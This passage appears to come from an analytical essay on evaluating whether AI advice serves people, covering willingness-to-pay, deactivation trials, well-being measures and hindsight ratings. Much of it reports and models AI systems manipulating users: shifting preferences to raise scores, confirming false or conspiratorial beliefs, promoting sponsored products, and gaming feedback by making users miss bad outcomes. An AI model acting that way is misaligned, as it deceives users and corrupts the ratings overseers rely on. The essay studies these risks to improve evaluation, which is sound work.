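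*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence about AI. Parents of teenagers were asked what they would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading AI model for their child. They bid over 60% more when they assumed that 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than when they assumed that 20% did. Some parents also read that students who had used AI without restrictions later did worse in tests without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on learning, but their bids barely changed. Yet 57% of them preferred a world in which no students could use AI, compared with 44% of parents who had not read this. A parent's bid can therefore accurately measure what she will do for her child without being a good measure of what she thinks is good for children.

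### What people would accept to give up chatbots

In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a sum between $1 and $500. The estimated mean value was $124.50 and the median about $11. The mean is much higher because a minority values chatbots very highly, and 12% of respondents would have refused even $500. The question was hypothetical, so these figures may be biased in the same way as people's answers about imaginary purchases.

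*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment with 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Some gave up AI for 14 days and the others for one. Those who stopped for longer became less lonely, and the difference was still there two weeks later.

Together, the studies resemble the Facebook results, in that users put a substantial value on something that seems to leave them lonelier. But the studies had different participants, and the deactivation experiment included only people willing to stop for $40 a week. That excluded anyone who valued a chatbot much more, perhaps because their work depends on it or they have few people to talk to, and losing it might affect them quite differently. Users might also care about things other than loneliness. Someone who spends an hour a day learning to program with ChatGPT might accept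 being a little lonelier.

### Deciding which outcomes count

Any measure of how well a person is doing includes a judgement about what matters to her. Developers often start with what they can count, such as time spent on the product. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) reports that, among about 2,000 Claude users, how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their well-being than how much they used Claude. This is a correlation, and people who are already doing well may approach AI differently. Even so, it makes hours of use a doubtful substitute for asking people how they are.

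Different questions about well-being can also give different results. The participants who left Facebook reported higher well-being in the final survey, but the improvement was not statistically significant when the researchers asked about their mood in short daily text messages. A team that had used only the text messages would have reported no clear benefit.

The deeper problem is that people sometimes knowingly choose what will make them less happy. In 2012, Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues asked people about hypothetical decisions, including one between a well-paid job that left less time for sleep and a lower-paid job with better hours. People usually chose the option they expected to make them happier, but there were systematic exceptions. A sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status helped explain their choices even after the researchers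 accounted for expected happiness.

A woman who moves home to care for her dying father might earn less, sleep badly and become more anxious over the next year. A researcher who checked only those three outcomes would conclude that an AI was wrong to predict she would want to go, even though she expected all three and would go again. To count the prediction as correct, the researcher would have to include something like being with her father among the outcomes and give it enough weight.

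The researcher needs a source for that weight. If the researcher asks her in advance which outcomes should count, her answer is a stated preference. If the researcher infers the weight from her earlier decisions, the researcher faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. If the researcher picks it, the test measures how well the AI serves the researcher's idea of a good life. The difficulty is smaller for outcomes that almost everyone cares about. For example, few people would object to a test that marked down a financial assistant whose users lost their savings to fraud.

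### Combining the checks

Because each check rests on different assumptions, a disagreement between them can be informative. Suppose someone demands a high price to give up an app but feels better without it. Further offers can help show why, without requiring her to explain herself. If she will pay for a limit on her use, weak self-control is a likely explanation. If she will pay to switch the app off for all her friends but not for herself alone, she is probably in the kind of trap Bursztyn and colleagues describe. If she turns down both offers after seeing how her mood changed, she may value something the well-being questions missed.

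The Facebook study provides a template for this. Researchers would record a person's price, randomly assign her to one option, measure outcomes she had agreed should count, and then ask for her price again. A French trial, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, includes some of these steps for AI. Participants complete two surveys, four weeks apart, on how lonely they are and how much they would need to be paid to stop using AI for personal matters for a week. They also report how often they eat alone and see friends, which is easier than reporting a feeling.

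The effect on well-being would still be an average over a group, as in the trial of GPT-4o's advice, whereas a price is specific to one person.

When all the checks agree, how much that proves depends on whether they could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that a prediction is as likely to be right as wrong, and that each of three checks gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time. If their errors are independent and all three support the prediction, the probability that it is right is

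0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520, or about 98%.

Now suppose that half of each check's errors have a common cause, which makes all three wrong together 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, each check errs independently with probability 1/9, so that its total error rate is still 20%. The probability becomes

0.9 × (8/9)³ / [0.9 × (8/9)³ + 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³] = 0.632 / 0.733, or about 86%.

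The chance that the prediction is wrong has risen from less than 2% to about 14%, although no single check has become less accurate.

Choices, moods and later ratings can all agree because they depend on the same false belief. A woman who wrongly believes that her partner has deceived her may leave him, feel relieved for months, and say a year later that leaving was the right decision. All three would support an AI's prediction that she wanted to leave, but all three would depend on her mistake. A record that doesn't depend on what she believes, such as the messages her partner actually sent, would be a better test than asking her another question.

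## Whether an AI can influence the results of these checks

The woman who leaves her partner over a deception that never happened may have got the idea from the AI. If she described his behaviour to it and it replied that he was lying, the same AI that predicted she would want to leave also gave her a reason to. Her choice, her relief and her later rating would all support the prediction, but the AI would have helped cause all three.

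An AI that advises a person can influence the results of every check, because each compares a prediction with what she later thinks of the advice, what she picks, or how her life is going. The advice affects what she believes and does, so the AI helps produce the evidence people will use to judge it. An AI that only made predictions and kept them to itself could not affect this evidence.

### Beliefs, options and measured quantities

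A later rating depends on what the person believes happened. The hindsight method of Liang and colleagues deals with part of this problem, but their formalism assumes that what the rater observes depends only on the state of the world, not on anything the assistant said.

That assumption fails when the AI also shapes what the rater later believes. Suppose a customer unpacks her television and asks the same chatbot whether the picture is really 8K. What she learns about the outcome now depends partly on the chatbot's answer, so misleading her can again raise the rating. Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because she can misunderstand consequences she has already seen. Liang and colleagues also treat her preferences as fixed, so their analysis leaves out advice that changes what she likes.

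A person's choice depends on her tastes and on the options she considers. Real stakes give her a reason to choose carefully, but only among the options she knows about. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants picked a real e-book to receive after the experiment, in some conditions with help from an AI instructed to promote sponsored titles. They could then keep the book or take $1 instead. Someone who kept a sponsored book might still have preferred another title that the AI didn't mention. The researchers therefore recorded separately whether people picked a sponsored book, whether they kept it, and whether they noticed any persuasion.

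People's opinions of an AI may not reveal its influence on them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that participants in an experiment on personalised advice reconsidered their rankings more often and moved them closer to the AI's, but their evaluations of the AI did not detectably change.

Long-run outcomes don't have to depend on anyone's beliefs, but an AI can improve the outcomes researchers measure while worsening the ones they don't. If they judge a career assistant by its users' incomes a year later, it will do well by recommending jobs with high pay and long hours. The users might hardly see their children as a result, and the income data would be accurate but wouldn't show this.

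### Earlier, current and later preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when an AI can change the preferences used to score it. In one example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he was or returns him to his ordinary state. Bob values these actions differently depending on whether he is a conspiracy theorist.

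| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI makes this decision once a day for three days and Bob starts out ordinary. The total score depends on which version of Bob does the scoring.

| Preferences used for scoring | Nothing for three days | Conspiracy theories for three days |
|---|---|---|
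| Bob's initial preferences | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob's preferences at the time | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's final preferences | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

Scoring by *final preferences* gives the AI the strongest incentive to change Bob, because his original objections never count. Converting him would score higher even if the AI had only one day (100 against 10). Hindsight ratings come closest to this rule. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback also resembles it, since annotators judge an answer after it has affected them.

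Scoring by *current preferences*, as when a service counts each day's clicks or purchases, penalizes the AI for Bob's objection on the first day. Over two days, converting him scores −100 + 100 = 0, which is worse than the 20 for doing nothing. Over three days or more, converting him scores higher. A longer test can therefore reward influence more. But a shorter test isn't always safer, because some kinds of influence raise the score immediately and do their damage later, as when clickbait gets clicks but leads readers to distrust the site.

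Scoring an AI by a person's *initial preferences* protects ordinary Bob. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when he met the AI, this rule would reward it for keeping him one, and for drawing him back if he lost interest. The rule can also reward changing someone. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI scored by his initial ambition would urge him into poetry and keep him there.

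Another example in the paper uses exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After she exercises, she is glad it nudged her and wants more nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. But a formula based only on the numbers can't give both answers, so someone has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

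Carroll and colleagues compared eight scoring rules and found that each could either encourage objectionable influence or make the AI too cautious to be much use. The most cautious rule lets the AI act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to inaction. This rule protects Bob but also forbids the nudge to Diana. Bob's and Diana's cases are small and invented, so they show what a scoring rule can reward, not how often real systems behave this way.

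### Regret and continued belief among Claude users

The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues provides some evidence from real users. They checked 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs, replace her value judgements, or lead her to act against her own values. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of the conversations, signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%, and signs that a user had taken an action that didn't reflect her values in 0.018%. The last two figures are probably underestimates, since they include only what users mentioned.

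In the separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share of thumbs up was above average where there was a moderate or severe risk and where users had adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users had acted on Claude's words, which they often regretted.

The low ratings are some of the best real-world evidence for asking users in hindsight, because they fit the pattern Liang and colleagues' theory predicts. A developer who saw only the typical rating would have missed the problem, but might have found it by asking users again after they had acted.

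The high ratings are equally good evidence against relying on hindsight. Most of the users with false beliefs went on believing what Claude had confirmed, even though some of them had lost money or relationships by acting on it. Conversations with users who thought they were the targets of a conspiracy suggest how this can happen. These users took Claude's agreement as proof and built theories that no evidence could refute. A user like this who loses her job may conclude that the conspirators got her fired, so learning the outcome would make her more confident in the advice.

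Hindsight can therefore correct a rating only if the person can recognise the outcome as a bad sign. A cold reply from an ex is hard to explain away, but someone who already expects persecution can easily explain away a lost job.

The contrast between the two groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because the software sorted conversations partly by what users said in them. It treated "I regretted it instantly" as a sign that the user rejected an action, and "you've opened my eyes" as a sign that the user had adopted a belief. Users who write the first are likely to click thumbs down, and those who write the second are likely to click thumbs up, so some of the difference in ratings comes from how the groups were defined.

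The data are also observational. People who go to a chatbot for agreement may rate it generously whatever it says, and people who bother to rate a conversation may differ from those who don't. Each conversation has only one overall rating, so nobody can compare a person's opinion before and after the outcome, or know how she would have rated a different answer. AI models also did the classifying. More than 95% of their judgements were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a model that confused "mild" with "moderate" would still be within one level.

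### Choosing an AI after talking to one

Tastes are harder to test than beliefs because there is no fact to compare them with, but an experiment can show whether a conversation changes them. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or with a stranger. Regardless of their choice, they were then randomly assigned to a five-minute text chat with either a stranger or an AI (GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other). Among the 944 people analysed across the two experiments, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said afterwards that they would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

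Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again. Their figures for the four combinations of choice and partner show that the preference for AI rose by about 2 percentage points, from 67.7%, among people who talked to an AI, and fell by about 17 points, from 62.2%, among people who talked to a person. Most of the gap, however, seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and found it less uncomfortable than they had feared, since they rated their listener as much less judgemental than they had expected. The study had no group that talked to nobody, so it is hard to say how much either conversation changed people's preferences.

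A longer trial, run with OpenAI, gives clearer evidence of a shift towards AI. It followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues, and whether they would choose a human. They could choose both.

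| Daily topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

All participants used ChatGPT, but the preference for AI rose only in groups whose conversations could become personal. The groups differed at the start, though the analysis adjusted for this. A more serious limit is that the results cover fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Participants also had nothing at stake when they stated their preferences.

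Suppose an AI had predicted on the first day that everyone in the personal group would choose an AI for personal issues. The prediction would have been correct for 31.6% of them that day and 43.2% four weeks later. Its accuracy would have risen because the conversations changed people's choices, even though the AI had learned nothing about them.

The new preference isn't necessarily a mistake. In the shorter experiments, people who talked to an AI found it more supportive than they had expected, so they may have learned something true about it. But Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a friendlier chatbot left people more interested in AI companions but no healthier emotionally. Either way, once an AI has helped form a preference, that preference is no longer independent evidence that the AI was right.

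In the experiments, people rated AI support above human support only if they had chosen an AI. But a language model graded the AI's messages as no more empathetic towards these people than towards those who had wanted a human. An AI that persuades someone to choose an option may therefore raise their later rating of it without improving the option.

### Auditing an AI and training it

A developer can use a check to *audit* an AI, measuring how well it does, or as a *training target*, adjusting the AI until it scores better. An AI under audit can still influence the result, but it has not been rewarded for doing so. Training on the check rewards any behaviour that raises the score, including unintended ways of influencing the result.

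Suppose people rate advice +1 if they think it turned out well and −1 if they think it turned out badly. Let p be the probability that it really turns out well, and d the probability that someone recognises a bad outcome as bad. If people always recognise a good outcome, the average rating is

p + (1 − p)(1 − d) − (1 − p)d = 1 − 2(1 − p)d.

With p = 0.7 and d = 0.8, the average rating is 0.52. Improving the advice so that p = 0.8 raises the average to 0.68. Keeping the same advice but making people less likely to recognise its failures, so that d = 0.5, raises it to 0.70. Training on the rating would slightly favour the second change. An audit would report the same numbers but would not push the AI towards either change.

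In Liang and colleagues' study with 200 people, the hindsight rating was an audit of the assistant trained on immediate ratings. It was close to the training target for the assistant trained with hindsight, so a high score there was less surprising. The better evidence for that second assistant is its higher "true utility", which the researchers calculated from the product table and which no conversation could alter.

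An audit can gradually become a target even if the developer never trains on it. Suppose a developer audits 20 versions of an assistant and releases the one with the best score. Suppose also that the score is the sum of the real quality of the advice and the assistant's influence on the people who rate it, and that these two vary independently and by the same amount. On average, the released version will be 1.32 standard deviations above the mean in both quality and influence, so half of the apparent improvement is influence.

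A developer who keeps an audit separate from training gives up information that could improve the AI. If hindsight ratings are more accurate than immediate ones, for example, reserving them for audits means training on less accurate ratings. But training on feedback that could serve as a check is also risky, as shown by the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, which had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to training. A reasonable compromise is to train on one check and reserve another, with different weaknesses, for occasional audits.

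### Sealed predictions and random assignment

A developer can record an AI's prediction before the AI has any contact with the person, and store it where neither the AI nor the person can change it to fit what happens later. Recording it this early also ensures that the AI doesn't simply report a preference it has just created in the person. However, the prediction is less accurate, because the AI has to make it before the conversation from which it would learn the most.

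Sealing a prediction doesn't prevent the AI from making it come true. In the trial of GPT-4o's personal advice, about three-quarters of participants said they had followed it. An AI that guessed at random what someone would do and then advised them to do it might be right about three-quarters of the time. A separate system that hasn't seen the prediction could give the advice, but if developers trained both systems in similar ways, its advice might still favor the predicted choice.

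*Random assignment* can measure how much of an AI's accuracy comes from its advice. Suppose an AI predicts that each of 1,000 people would rather move to Lisbon than to Leeds. It recommends Lisbon to a random half, and describes both cities to the rest without recommending either. If 80% of the first group and 55% of the second choose Lisbon, the recommendation accounts for 25 percentage points. The AI's accuracy on people it didn't steer is only 55%, hardly better than a coin flip. Shi and colleagues' experiments are a useful model because they recorded each person's choice first, then randomly decided whether that person got it.

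This comparison leaves half the people without advice that might have helped them, which is acceptable for a choice of film but not for a warning about fraud or a dangerous symptom. Being refused can also affect the result, as it did when people who wanted a human got an AI and rated it less favourably than people who had asked for an AI. The comparison also leaves Diana's problem unsolved. About 125 more people went to Lisbon because of the recommendation, but the experiment can't show which people they were, or whether the recommendation misled them or helped them see what they wanted.

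### Unadvised people and independent records

The AI decides what to include even in a neutral description of two cities. A stricter comparison uses people the AI has never advised. Carroll and colleagues similarly define influence as the difference between how someone's preferences develop with the AI and how they would have developed without it. They admit that "without it" can be hard to define, since a news feed, for example, has to show something. In their clickbait case, they treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences compared with such a baseline, but says the right baseline depends on the cultural and developmental context.

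Finding unadvised people is also getting harder. People who avoid AI by choice differ from those who use it, so a fair comparison would have to keep a random group away from it, perhaps for months. METR's second experiment had difficulty because many developers refused to do even half their tasks without AI. Even people who never use a chatbot talk to friends who do. An unadvised preference also isn't always a better guide. Someone who has never heard of a job can't want it, and an AI that tells her about it may help her.

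To check whether a user's belief is false, researchers need records that the AI doesn't control, such as a bank statement, a product table or the messages a partner sent. In the Claude study, Sharma and colleagues had only the conversations, so a classifier had to judge from them whether a belief was false. With outside records, researchers could have compared the ratings of users who were right with those of users who were wrong.

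The main drawback is the loss of privacy. Many people would refuse to share their messages or bank statements with a company that wants to test its chatbot, and those with the most to hide might be the people the AI had served worst. Independent records may also become scarcer as people let AI assistants write their emails and manage their calendars, because the assistant then produces part of the record.

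Records are better evidence of what happened than of what people want. A bank statement can show that a woman lost $5,000 on an investment her AI recommended, whatever the AI has told her about it since. But it can't show whether she would have accepted the risk if the AI had described it honestly.
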